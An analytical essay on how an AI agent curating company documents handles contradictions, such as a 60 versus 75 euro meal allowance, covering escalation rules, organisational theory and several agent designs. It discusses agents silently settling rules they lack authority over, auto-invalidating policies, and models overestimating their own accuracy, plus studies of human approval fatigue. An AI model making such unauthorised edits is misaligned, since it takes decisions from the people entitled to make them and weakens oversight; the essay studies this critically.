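One argument for silent resolution is that most contradictions in a collection are trivial, and if the agent adds a note wherever it settles one, readers will learn to ignore the notes, including the few that matter. A reader who only wants to know how much they can spend on dinner may also be better off with one answer that is usually right than with an explanation of how the documents conflict.

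The first part of this argument is convincing. An old staff newsletter that gives the allowance as 55 euros conflicts with the policy, but hardly anyone will base an expense claim on it. Some apparent conflicts need no warning. The Swiss rate, for example, only needs a clear statement of scope.

The claim that notes tire readers is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in document collections. Some of the Wikipedia editors who tried CLAIRE complained about false alarms, but the study did not test whether people stop paying attention. Even so, if the agent adds 200 notes and only ten would change what a reader does, the other 190 waste the reader's time.

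The wish for a single answer is a weaker reason for silence, because the agent can give one and still disclose the conflict. Reporting conflicts also doesn't seem to crowd out other information. Miao and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, and those that recognised more conflicts also covered more of the relevant content in their answers. With so few models, several of them from the same family, this could be a coincidence, but it doesn't support the idea that disclosure makes answers less complete.

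More importantly, the argument about tired readers applies only to notes that readers see. A log entry doesn't distract them, and it keeps the rejected statement, the reason for rejecting it and the information needed to reverse the edit. An agent can therefore log trivial conflicts without noting them on the page, and send the owner a periodic list. The table shows how this might work.

| Conflict | Note on the page | Message to the owner | Entry in the log |
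|---|---|---|---|
| An old newsletter gives the allowance as 55 euros | No | No | Yes |
| Two pages place the same printer on different floors | No | In a monthly list | Yes |
| A wiki page still gives 60 euros after finance has formally raised the rate to 75 | No | In a monthly list | Yes |
| The policy gives 60 euros and the sales page 75, with no record of a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two procedures give different steps for a gas alarm | Yes | At once | Yes |

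The agent can reasonably leave the first three conflicts unmentioned on the page. Readers won't act on the newsletter, a wrong choice about the printer would only send someone on a short walk, and finance has already made the decision that the wiki page needs to reflect. Leaving the last two unmentioned is not reasonable, because people will act on the answer, a mistake could cost them money or put them in danger, and nobody entitled to decide has done so.

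The agent still has to judge which conflicts are trivial, and it can get this wrong too. The size of the difference is a poor guide, as with the appeal deadlines of 14 and 15 days. Automatically sorting conflicts by type isn't reliable enough either, since even the best decision model Khatri and colleagues tested mislabelled about a third of the queries.

A company can reduce this risk by listing the subjects on which the agent must always disclose a choice, such as payments, deadlines, safety and legal rights. For everything else, someone can read a random sample of the logged choices each month and add a subject to the list when a conflict that seemed trivial turns out to have mattered.

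## What a contradiction can reveal about the organisation

At least three sequences of events could have produced the four allowance documents. In the first, finance approved the increase to 75 euros in December 2025, but nobody updated the policy. In the second, the director proposed the increase and nobody approved it. In the third, nobody decided anything, but sales managers began approving claims at 75 euros a day and finance accepted them.

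Changing the policy to 75 would be right in the first history. In the second, it would grant an increase that nobody authorised, and in the third, it would extend a practice that finance had tolerated in one team to the whole company. The agent therefore needs to know how the contradiction arose before it can choose a fix.

### Three histories of the same documents

The first history is an ownership gap, where nobody is responsible for keeping a document correct or the person responsible has stopped doing it. The company's rule is 75 euros, and only the written version is out of date.

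The second is an unsettled decision, where somebody has raised a question that nobody with the authority to decide has answered. The policy still applies, so the rate is 60.

The third is policy drift, in which practice or circumstances gradually move away from a written rule while its text stays the same. The written rule is 60, but it is harder to say what employees are entitled to. In Germany, for example, a benefit that an employer pays repeatedly and without reservation can become part of the employment contract. A curation agent shouldn't try to decide such entitlements.

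The files and the accounts may contain enough evidence to tell the three apart.

| Evidence | Approved, policy not updated | Proposed, never approved | Paid without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval records | A signed approval with a start date | A request with no reply, or a refusal | Nothing |
| Edit history of the sales page | Figure added after the approval | Figure added after the director's message | Figure added after the first claims at 75 |
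| Payments since January | 75 euros for everyone | 60 euros, with higher claims cut back | 75 for sales, 60 for other staff |
| Owner of the policy | Has left, with no successor | Still there, perhaps with a question to answer | Still there, and may see the claims |

No single row is enough to tell which history is correct. Payments of 75 euros to sales staff fit both the first history and the third, so the agent also has to check what other departments received. The logo added to the policy in February 2026 can help if the agent can see who added it. If the policy's owner added it, they had the document open a month after the supposed increase and left the figure at 60, which counts against the first history. If a designer added it, the agent can't infer anything about the rate from the edit.

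A missing approval is only limited evidence that the increase is unofficial, because finance may have approved it in an email or a meeting. Suppose the three histories are equally likely before the search, and the agent would find an approval 70% of the time if one existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability of the first history, in which the increase is official, falls from 33% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 1 + 1), or 13%.

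Each history also concerns different people. The agent should report an ownership gap to the head of finance, because the owner named on the policy may have left. It should send an unsettled decision to whoever can approve the rate, and tell the sales manager that the question is open. For policy drift, it needs to tell both the policy's owner and the person who approves claims, because they may work in the same department without either knowing what the other is doing.

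It is easier to notice that documents lack an owner by looking at many contradictions together than by looking at one. If 30 of a company's 40 unresolved contradictions involve policies owned by the same manager, who has since left, appointing a successor will probably do more good than making 30 separate corrections. An agent that had quietly fixed each page would have hidden this pattern.

The histories can also overlap. For example, the director may have proposed 75, the policy's owner may have left before replying, and the sales team may have gone ahead anyway. The agent should then report all the evidence instead of giving the case a single label.

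### How a rule can change while its text stays the same

"Drift" has a narrower meaning in political science. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses it for changes in a policy's operation or effect without significant changes to its structure. Drift happens mainly because circumstances change. American social programmes kept most of their rules after the 1970s, but jobs and families became less secure, so the same rules protected people from less of the risk they faced.

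Hacker distinguishes drift from three other kinds of change by how easily people can adapt a policy from within and how easily they can change it formally.

| Kind of change | Adapting the policy from within | Changing it formally | Allowance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Hard | Hard | The rate stays at 60 while restaurant prices rise |
| Conversion | Easy | Hard | Managers treat 60 as a guide and sign off 75 |
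| Layering | Hard | Easier, if the old policy stays | Finance keeps the 60 and adds a supplement for client dinners |
| Revision | Easy | Easy | Finance changes the rate to 75 |

By this table, the sales team's practice is closer to conversion than to drift, because people changed how they applied the rule. In everyday use, "policy drift" covers both. The distinction is still useful to an agent because the two leave different evidence. Conversion shows up in payments, and sometimes in a local page that describes the practice. Drift in Hacker's sense may produce no contradiction. If restaurant prices rose by 4% a year from March 2023, a traveller would need about 67.50 euros in March 2026 to buy what 60 euros bought at the start. Every document could still list 60, and a consistency check would find nothing wrong until someone wrote down a different figure.

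The sales page is valuable even if its figure has no authority, because it may be the first written sign that 60 euros no longer pays for a day's meals. An agent that changes the figure back to 60 removes that sign without addressing why the figures differed.

Hacker's main argument is that drift is often deliberate. Opponents who cannot abolish a popular programme can still block the updates it needs. For example, a 1974 law on employee benefits exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time. Companies later rushed to set up such plans, and from then on they only had to prevent Congress from revising the clause.

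Something similar could explain the second history. A finance manager who doesn't want to pay 75 can leave the director's proposal unanswered, which keeps the rate at 60 without putting a refusal on record. If the agent then corrects the sales page to 60, it enforces a decision that the manager avoided making. But Hacker studied national programmes, where passing a law takes many votes. Finance could change a meal allowance in an afternoon, so neglect is a more likely explanation in a company than in Congress.

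### Conflicts that companies never fully resolve

Organisational researchers have long argued that companies can work well without settling their internal disagreements. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of groups with different goals that achieves only a "quasi-resolution" of conflict. It gives each department its own part of a problem, accepts results that are good enough for everyone, and attends to competing goals at different times. Spare money also helps, because it leaves departments with less to fight over.

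*Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, a later study based on the book's simulation of two competing firms, lists quasi-resolution alongside problem-driven search, in which a firm looks for a solution only once it has a problem. Together, the two ideas suggest that pages within a department should mostly agree, because its staff use them together, and that most contradictions should be between pages from different departments. They also suggest that nobody will compare those pages until a problem arises, such as a rejected claim.

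In the allowance case, finance may care about the travel budget and sales about keeping its staff. If 20 salespeople each travel 30 days a year, the extra 15 euros a day costs 9,000 euros a year, and finance may well prefer paying that to arguing with sales. Having separate pages lets both departments tolerate the difference. If an agent merges the pages, one department's figure has to replace the other's, although neither department asked for a decision.

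The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that organisations remember mostly by doing. People who process expense claims every week do it from habit, and the manual matters mainly when something goes wrong. The staff who pay 75 euros could therefore carry on for years without opening the policy. The policy would then be a poor guide to actual practice, even if it has full authority as a rule.

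Their other idea is that a routine is also a truce. Employees and managers have different interests, but day-to-day work continues because they have stopped contesting who does what and on what terms, many of which are unwritten. This closely fits the third history, in which the sales team doesn't ask finance to raise the official rate, finance doesn't reject the team's claims, and each side has a document that suits it.

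If there is such a truce, either edit the agent could make would break it. Changing the sales page to 60 would take away something the sales team had won, and would erase what may be the only written evidence that an understanding existed. Changing the policy to 75 would give every department a concession that finance had made only to sales.

### Rules written for outsiders

Some formal rules exist largely because people outside the organisation expect them. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argue that organisations adopt departments, programmes and procedures that make them look proper and rational to regulators, investors and the public. This brings them support even if the work becomes no more efficient. One of their examples is the no-smoking sign, which protects an organisation from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

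These rules cause two kinds of inconsistency. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when a required curriculum doesn't suit a teacher's students. The rules also come from different outside bodies and can contradict each other. For example, everyone from the national government to the individual teacher may claim to decide what a school teaches.

Meyer and Rowan say that organisations cope by "decoupling", which means separating the formal rules from the work and from each other. This keeps the rules respectable while still letting the work get done. Managers inspect less, keep goals vague and leave staff to sort out the details informally, sometimes in breach of the rules.

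The theory of decoupling predicts that contradictions will often be between a document written for outsiders and one written for staff. Suppose a company's security policy requires managers to review every employee's access rights each quarter, because a certification body demands it, while the IT team's runbook tells staff to review only administrators' accounts. If an agent changes the runbook to match the policy, staff get instructions they may not have time to follow, and the company loses its record of what they actually do. If the agent changes the policy to match the runbook, the company may lose its certificate.

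The theory explains why such contradictions exist but doesn't justify them. The certification body presumably wants the reviews to happen, and an attacker may use an account that nobody has reviewed. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations are more effective overall. They accept that decoupling can make an organisation ineffective, but suggest it may also help in the long run by binding people to act in good faith.

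They also conclude that an organisation damages its legitimacy when it openly admits that its formal structure doesn't fit the work. A dispute marker added to the security policy to record that staff don't follow it would be such an admission, and an auditor could read it. The company may need that admission to fix the problem, but a person should decide where to make it.

### Vague wording that somebody wanted

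An agent may also mistake deliberate vagueness for careless writing. Eisenberg (1984) argues that clarity is not a sensible standard for judging communication in organisations, because people there pursue several, sometimes conflicting, goals. Deliberate vagueness, or "strategic ambiguity", can let people with different views support the same statement, make change easier, and preserve the position of those who already have standing.

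The finance director's message may be deliberately vague. "We are moving to 75 in the new year" encourages the sales team without committing finance to a date or naming who qualifies. If the increase falls through, the director can say it was only a plan. Similarly, teams in Zurich and Lisbon can both accept a policy that allows "reasonable meal costs". If an agent replaces "reasonable" with "up to 60 euros" because most claims are below that amount, it has written a new, stricter rule rather than clarified the existing one.

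Eisenberg's argument applies better to vague wording than to conflicting figures. If 60 appears on one page and 75 on another, both figures are exact, and giving both would be an awkward way to keep options open. An agent that finds conflicting numbers should therefore treat deliberate ambiguity as an unlikely explanation. It becomes more plausible when the numbers depend on a vague phrase such as "we" or "in the new year".

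Vagueness also has drawbacks, and researchers disagree about how to weigh them. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe one body of work that treats ambiguity as a lasting obstacle to collective action and another that treats it as a resource. Annette Markham's 1996 case study of a small design company looked at ambiguity from the employees' side. According to the summary in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication*, leaders may use ambiguity to invite different views, but unequal power may keep staff from expressing them freely. Similarly, the vague message about the allowance leaves the director some discretion, but an employee who reads it as a promise may end up 60 euros short after four days in Lyon.

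When a document is deliberately vague, an agent can leave the wording alone but still report how different teams are applying it and ask the author whether the differences are intended.

### How many contradictions are just neglected copies?

A simpler, opposing view is that most contradictions come from neglected copies. Someone pasted a figure, the figure changed, and nobody updated the copy. On this view, reading a truce or a political strategy into an old wiki page wastes time, and an agent should correct the copy and move on.

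This view may well be right about most contradictions, since people seldom update the figures they copy. Many of the numerical contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia were off by a single unit, which looks more like carelessness than politics. But Wikipedia doesn't have a company's departments, so its contradictions can't show how often company documents conflict because a decision is still open. Nobody seems to have published a count of contradictions in company documents by cause.

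Another objection is that the organisational theories explain too much. An agent could use quasi-resolution, truces, decoupling or strategic ambiguity to justify preserving any mistake. Hacker's theory rests on the history of particular programmes, but the others are general accounts of how organisations behave, and none of the theories was designed for sorting wiki pages. They are useful only where they lead to something the agent can check, such as different payments in different departments.

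A fairly good test for a neglected copy is whether its figure used to be official. If the policy's history shows that the allowance was 55 euros until 2023, a newsletter from 2022 that gives 55 is an old copy, and no one needs to investigate the editor's motives. The sales page fails this test, since 75 has never appeared in any version of the policy. The test isn't perfect, because a mistyped copy would also contain a figure that was never official, and a team might go back to an old rate on purpose.

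Even if the large majority of contradictions come from neglected copies, the rest still matter. Suppose 170 of 200 do, and an agent treats all 200 as if they did. It will be right 85% of the time, but it will also have settled 30 open questions that were for other people to decide.

A company can estimate what proportion of its own contradictions come from neglected copies by tracing a random sample to their causes. If 40 out of 50 do, the true share is probably between 67% and 89%. That is precise enough to decide whether the agent may correct old copies that pass the test without asking anyone.

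### Reopening a compromise that works

Reporting a contradiction can also cause trouble. If finance has been quietly paying the sales team 75 euros, a formal report forces the director to make a choice that nobody had to make before. Approving the rate may bring demands from every other department, and refusing it means cutting what the sales team receives. The objection is that an agent that only reports conflicts still intervenes in the company, and does so without understanding what it is disturbing.

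*When Truces Collapse*, which followed the routines for adjusting prices over time, offers some evidence for the mechanism. The sales and marketing groups interpreted the market differently, but their truce held when price changes were minor. Major changes put the truce at risk and brought a hidden conflict over information and interests into the open. This matters for a curation agent because groups can work together for a long time while holding incompatible views, and the size of a question affects whether raising it starts a fight. A query about one traveller's claim is less likely to start one than a proposal to set a single rate for the whole company.

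Inspection can itself do harm. Meyer and Rowan argue that it challenges the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith, which lowers morale. If staff come to see the agent as an inspector, they may also stop writing down what they really do. The sales team could delete its page and keep the figure in a private chat, which would remove the contradiction but also take useful information out of the collection.

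But a compromise can work well for the people who are part of it and badly for others. Engineers who travel to the same city and eat in the same restaurants get 60 euros because they don't know about the arrangement in sales. A new salesperson who reads only the policy also claims 60. None of them agreed to the compromise, and the contradiction may be their only chance to find out about it. The objection has even less force where the compromise is about safety or the law. If two teams have an unspoken understanding that nobody follows the full procedure for a gas alarm, somebody should disturb it.

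An agent that edits can't avoid the problem by staying silent, either. If it changes the sales page to 60, it ends the arrangement just as surely as a report would, and does so before anyone can argue about it. An agent avoids intervening only if it leaves both pages unchanged, and then the engineers keep losing 15 euros a day.

The objection affects how an agent should raise the matter. A dispute marker with an instruction to claim 60 euros for now is harmless in the second history, where finance has been paying 60 all along. In the third, it cuts the sales team's allowance before anyone has considered the question. So the agent should check recent payments before adding a provisional instruction. If people are being paid 75, it should first ask the policy's owner privately and leave the pages unchanged for a short, fixed time, unless someone could come to harm in the meantime.

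The owner may not be senior enough to settle the contradiction. *Truce Breaking and Remaking* (2015) draws on the private archives of Citibank's chief executive to examine how he changed the bank's routines during its 1990 financial crisis. It describes routines as resting on truces that concern both how people understand their work and what motivates them. A contradiction about a meal allowance should not need a chief executive, but a conflict between sales and finance may need someone with authority over both.

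### Leaving the decision to people

The July 2026 paper *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, by researchers at the software company SAP Signavio, argues that people must be involved in deciding which knowledge to add, change or discard, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. The reason it gives is that a shared store of rules affects how AI agents behave in every department that uses it, so one department's edit can change another's work. It therefore calls for each rule to have an owner, with procurement responsible for matching invoices, for example, and finance for payments.

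When two rules conflict, the software in the proposed design can suggest an update or a replacement, or flag the conflict. The expert who reviews the change can accept the suggestion, alter it, reject it or resolve the conflict another way.

The design gives every stored rule a field for its purpose, as well as its scope and the action it requires. If the policy's entry recorded that finance set the allowance at 60 euros to match a tax limit, a reviewer would know that raising it to 75 might have tax consequences. If the purpose was only to cover three ordinary meals, the reviewer could just check prices. The design also treats repeated corrections by staff as a "candidate update", so forty claims paid at 75 euros would be a reason to ask finance about the rate, but would not change the rule by themselves.

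The researchers tested the design on an invented purchasing department with nine documents. Five were relevant, and these contained 11 rules. An AI assistant handled ten purchase requests four times each and had to create or refuse each order as the rules required.

| What the assistant could consult | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| Passages found by ordinary RAG | 70% | 80% |
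| The organisational memory | 88% | 95% |

Ordinary RAG missed rules that apply to everything. When an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the search didn't fetch the finance rule that every purchase needs one, because the rule doesn't mention notebooks. Most of the memory's own errors were refusals of valid requests, which the researchers traced to a rule the software had stored with too broad a scope.

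The experiment supports storing rules separately with their scope attached, though it used only ten invented requests and two models that are now old. The researchers did not test conflicting sources, so the experiment does not show whether people resolve conflicts better than software does. They say they have yet to show that the design can handle such conflicts in a real company.

The case for human decisions therefore rests more on authority than on accuracy. A finance manager may judge the evidence worse than an agent would, and may also be a party to the truce with sales. If finance reviews the contradiction alone, someone who has never heard the sales team's side could quickly confirm the 60 euros. But if finance has the right to set the allowance, its answer becomes the company's rule, and an agent can't make that rule however well it reads the files.

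## Deciding which contradictions to send to a person

Whether a curation agent should escalate a contradiction depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do, how much better a reviewer would choose, and how much time and effort the review would take. Escalating every contradiction will give document owners more questions than they can answer, but an agent that never escalates will end up making company rules.

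### A rule for escalation

The rule needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the agent chooses rightly on its own.
- *q* is the chance that the reviewer chooses rightly.
- *L* is the cost of a wrong choice.
- *c* is the cost of a review, including any delay.
- *V* is the value to the document's owner of learning about the conflict.

If the agent decides alone, the company's expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If a person reviews the conflict, the company pays *c*, has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*, and gains *V*. Escalation is cheaper when

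*c* + (1 − *q*)*L* − *V* < (1 − *p*)*L*

which rearranges to

(*q* − *p*)*L* + *V* > *c*

Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 98%, a review costs 40 euros, and the owner gains nothing from hearing about the conflict.

| | *L* = 2,000 euros | *L* = 200 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of review, (*q* − *p*)*L* | 0.08 × 2,000 = 160 | 0.08 × 200 = 16 |
| Cost of review, *c* | 40 | 40 |
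| Cheaper option | Escalate, which saves 120 | Let the agent decide, which saves 24 |

The break-even point is a wrong choice that costs 40 / 0.08 = 500 euros.

The value of learning about the conflict, *V*, can change the second result. If finance values knowing that the sales team has adopted its own rate at 30 euros, the benefit rises to 16 + 30 = 46 euros and the agent should escalate. The same is true for any *V* above 24 euros. But *V* should include only the value of what the owner wouldn't learn otherwise. If finance would see the same conflict in a monthly list of settled cases, a separate question adds almost nothing, and the agent can settle the conflict and list it.

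*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same rule without *V* for a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger one. The small model should do so when *p* < *q* − *c*/*L*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that the reviewer is always right, which makes the threshold 1 − *c*/*L*. With 2,000 euros at stake, the first threshold is 96% and the second 98%, so the second rule sends slightly more cases to people.

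*L* is easy to underestimate because a wrong edit stays on the page. The difference is only 60 euros for one trip to Lyon, but 9,000 euros a year for the whole sales team. Anything that gets an error corrected sooner, such as a note on the page, lowers *L* and makes it safer for the agent to decide.

The agent can also look for more evidence before escalating. In Shaikh's model, continuing to work has value because new evidence may make escalation unnecessary. Suppose a search of finance's approval records costs 2 euros and settles the question half the time. With 2,000 euros at stake, immediate escalation costs 40 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 80 euros on average. Searching first, and escalating only if the search fails, costs 2 + 0.5 × 80 = 42 euros on average.

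### Estimating the agent's accuracy

The rule is simple to apply if the company knows *p*, but a model's own estimate is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. In some runs, the researchers told the model how accurate such predictions usually are. In others, they gave no figure and inferred the model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it escalated.

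The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, while their implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. An accurate overall estimate can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

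Models also escalated at different levels of risk. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. A company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could see its review queue grow several times over, even if its documents stayed the same.

Some models chose better between acting and escalating when the prompt stated how much worse a wrong answer was than a review. If a wrong answer was four times as bad, the model should act only when it was at least 75% likely to be right. Stating the ratio raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when the model also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved unless it reasoned first. After training on worked calculations, it made almost every choice correctly, but only when the prompt stated its accuracy. Without that number, it used a made-up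 figure and its score fell to about 84%. So a model can learn the arithmetic without learning to estimate *p*. Newer models may judge their own accuracy better, but a company should check this before relying on it.

Shaikh proves that the extra loss from a poor escalation policy depends on how far the estimates of *p* are from the truth, and concludes that better estimates matter more than a more sophisticated rule. The agent does worst when it is confident and wrong, because it then never asks a person.

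A company can estimate *p* by checking the agent's work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes teams that send low-confidence outputs to experts and also have people check a random sample of the confident ones. If people check 100 random decisions and find 90 correct, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. The company can then escalate conflicts with 2,000 euros at stake, where the threshold is 96%, and let the agent decide those with 200 at stake, where it is 78%. The sample doesn't show whether to escalate conflicts worth about 500 euros, where the threshold is 90%. The company should also sample each kind of conflict separately, since an agent that is good at spotting old phone numbers may be poor at recognising exceptions.

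Approval by a second AI system is a weak substitute for this check. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines a policy that lets an AI revise its answer up to ten times and release it once an automated verifier gives it the top score. The paper finds limits to relying on such scores and instead uses expert assessments to decide which release policies are reliable enough. Repeated attempts give errors more chances to pass. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, at least one of ten independent wrong answers will pass about 40% of the time.

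### A reviewer needs the authority to decide

Suppose the agent asks an experienced colleague in IT about the meal allowance. The colleague reads the same policy, chat message and sales page, and knows nothing more about what finance decided. They are about as likely as the agent to choose correctly, so (*q* − *p*)*L* is close to zero however much money is at stake. The company spends 40 euros on an approval that looks official but doesn't establish which document is right.

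The head of finance can resolve this contradiction better than any other reader, because finance knows whether it approved the increase and can set the rate if it didn't. Authority matters less for questions of fact, such as whether the phone number in the security policy still works.

*Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing scientific manuscripts, similarly separates advisory from authorising review. Language models comment on matters such as consistency and citations, and the manuscript's owner accepts, rejects or overrides their recommendations. The paper warns that if one model writes a claim and another approves it, the process may look like review even though no independent person is accountable. The colleague in IT could likewise give useful advice, for example by noticing that two allowances cover different staff, but finance would still make the decision.

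### How GVD divides the work

GVD, the system that Sediqin and colleagues published in September 2026, escalates according to how two rules are related and doesn't estimate *p* or *L*. It runs on a company's own computers with small models and no large language model. Separate software first splits each document into rules, which people approve. GVD then processes the document in five steps:

1. It converts each rule into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, averages them across the document, and selects up to five stored documents with similar averages.
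2. It puts the new document in a candidate's version family if at least 75% of the rules in each match the other's.
3. It compares each new rule with the most similar rule in the family's history. If the similarity is below 0.85, it stores the rule as new.
4. For the remaining pairs, an NLI model tests whether each rule entails or contradicts the other.
5. If the result is neutral, GVD examines the words that differ. It looks for changed values, reversed requirements and added clauses, and treats other differences as rewording.

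Matching in both directions keeps a short document from joining the family of a much longer one. Suppose a finance circular contains two rules, both of which closely match rules in a travel policy with 22. All of the circular's rules have a match in the policy, but only 9% of the policy's rules have one in the circular, so GVD starts a new family. With matching in one direction only, the system's F1 score for grouping documents fell from 0.971 to 0.944. (F1 combines how many true cases a system finds with how many of its findings are correct.)

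The NLI test in step 4 also runs in both directions, because testing only one can miss an exception. "Claim 60 euros a day, or 45 with breakfast" entails "claim 60 euros a day" only if a reader ignores the exception, but the shorter rule never entails the longer one.

| Relation | How GVD recognises it | What happens | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Each rule entails the other, or they differ only in wording | GVD discards the new copy | 2,719 |
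| New rule | The family contains no similar rule | GVD adds it | 1,173 |
| Refinement | Only one rule entails the other, or one has an added clause | A person reviews it, and GVD links it to the original rule | 194 |
| Contradiction | Either direction gives a contradiction score of at least 0.85 | A person reviews it before anything changes | 187 |
| Neutral | None of the above | GVD adds the rule | 123 |

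People received 381 of the 4,396 decisions (8.7%), including those involving changed values and reversed requirements. At 40 euros per review, these would cost 15,240 euros, compared with 175,840 euros for reviewing every decision.

The 8.7% depends heavily on how many duplicates the collection contains. Sediqin and colleagues replayed the 120 documents as 140 uploads, including 20 exact copies. Excluding the duplicates, people reviewed 22.7% of the decisions. On a separate set of 500 rule pairs labelled by experts, GVD achieved an F1 of 0.94 overall and 0.97 for contradictions.

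People also did more work than the 381 reviews, because they had already approved the roughly 3,900 rules that entered the system. A company that starts with unreviewed wiki pages would have to approve its rules first, or accept that GVD may add faulty ones automatically.

Sediqin and colleagues checked a sample of the automatic decisions for missed cases and found no contradictions, refinements or changed values. They don't state the sample size, so it is hard to know how reassuring this is. If they checked 50 decisions, the true miss rate could still be about 6%, or 240 of the 4,015 automatic decisions. If they checked 500, it would probably be below 0.6%, or 24 decisions.

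One of the paper's examples suggests how GVD could miss a real difference between rules. GVD labelled "commercial is announced and heard" and "commercial is announced and follows" as duplicates, and the paper presents this as correctly recognising a rewording. The two may be equivalent in the client's guidelines, but a commercial that somebody has heard is not obviously the same as one still to come. If the rules do differ, GVD has discarded one without showing it to anyone.

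GVD may also discard short exceptions, because it counts an added clause as substantial only if it contains at least three words of three letters or more. "Except in Switzerland" has only two such words, so if the NLI model classified the pair as neutral, GVD could discard the version with the exception as a duplicate.

GVD compares rules only within a version family, which is its largest gap for the allowance case. The sales page shares few rules with the finance policy, so it would start its own family, and GVD would never compare the two figures. The two-rule circular would have the same problem. GVD is a reasonable model for handling new versions of a policy, but a company would need a separate search for contradictions between departments' documents.

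### Systems that review everything, and one that repairs on its own

*Mitigating Knowledge Entropy*, presented at a workshop of the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes a system that decides whether to update an article or draft a new one. The system requires human review and gives the AI a reliability score, which changes with experts' feedback and helps reviewers decide where to look first. In production, it chose the correct action 88.2% of the time, up from 65.7%. The reported savings were 75% of authoring time and an estimated 430,000 dollars a year.

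Even so, about one in eight choices of action was wrong, and choosing the right action doesn't guarantee that the new text is correct. A reliability score is also a poor guide to what an error would cost. Suppose the agent is 95% reliable on gas alarm procedures, where a mistake costs 100,000 euros, and 70% reliable on printer locations, where it costs 10 euros. If the reviewer is 98% reliable, checking the alarm procedure is worth 3,000 euros and checking the printer location is worth 2.80 euros, but reviewers who began with the least reliable work would check the printer location first.

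*Mind the Gap* (2026) also requires a person to explicitly approve every change. An agent collects gaps in a service team's documentation, drafts a fix, checks the draft for factual consistency and submits it as a code review. This is a sensible way to start when there are few changes, but reviewing every spelling correction would leave people with less attention for serious conflicts.

*Absorbing Complexity* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for financial agents that gives the software more freedom. A regular maintenance pass looks for outdated items and possible merges, makes low-risk repairs by itself and queues high-impact changes for people. But most contradictions would never reach that queue, because the system immediately marks an older item as invalid when the agent stores a new one that contradicts it strongly enough.

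In the allowance case, the sales page would enter the store after the finance policy, so the system could invalidate the policy's figure of 60 euros without asking anyone. Replacing old information automatically may suit market information, where new data often makes old data useless, but it is a recency rule and has the same weaknesses when applied to company rules.

The evidence for the design comes from a simulation, in which invalidating old items reduced the use of outdated knowledge by about 97% and raised the quality score from 0.765 to 0.815. But the simulation subtracted 0.11 points for each use of outdated knowledge when invalidation was off and only 0.04 when it was on, so some of the gain in quality score comes from the scoring. Borjigin and colleagues report no results for the review queue, so the study doesn't show whether the software can distinguish a low-risk repair from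 a high-impact one.

| System | What the software changes alone | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| GVD | Duplicates and new rules | Contradictions, refinements and changed values |
| *Mitigating Knowledge Entropy* | Nothing without a review process | The AI's contributions, with a score to set priorities |
| *Mind the Gap* | Nothing | Every fix |
| Borjigin and colleagues | Contradicted items and low-risk repairs | High-impact changes |

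For contradictions between company rules, GVD's division is safer than the financial design because a person sees the conflict before anything changes. GVD could still use an estimate of *L* to decide which of its 381 cases a person should see today and which can wait for a monthly list.

### Reviewers who approve by default

All of these designs depend on reviewers who pay attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop looking closely at what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

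In a more worrying controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support switching users to that check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a document owner would.

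People also defer to suggestions in work they know well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong, and very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

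These results affect *q* in the escalation rule. If a reviewer catches a share *r* of the agent's wrong proposals and never overturns a correct one, then *q* = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). The table applies the measured rates to an agent that is right 90% of the time, when 2,000 euros are at stake and a review costs 40 euros.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals caught | *q* | Benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|
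| The reviewer assumed earlier | 80% | 0.980 | 160 euros |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 0.946 | 91 euros |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 0.920 | 39.60 euros |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 0.914 | 27.20 euros |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 0.905 | 10 euros |

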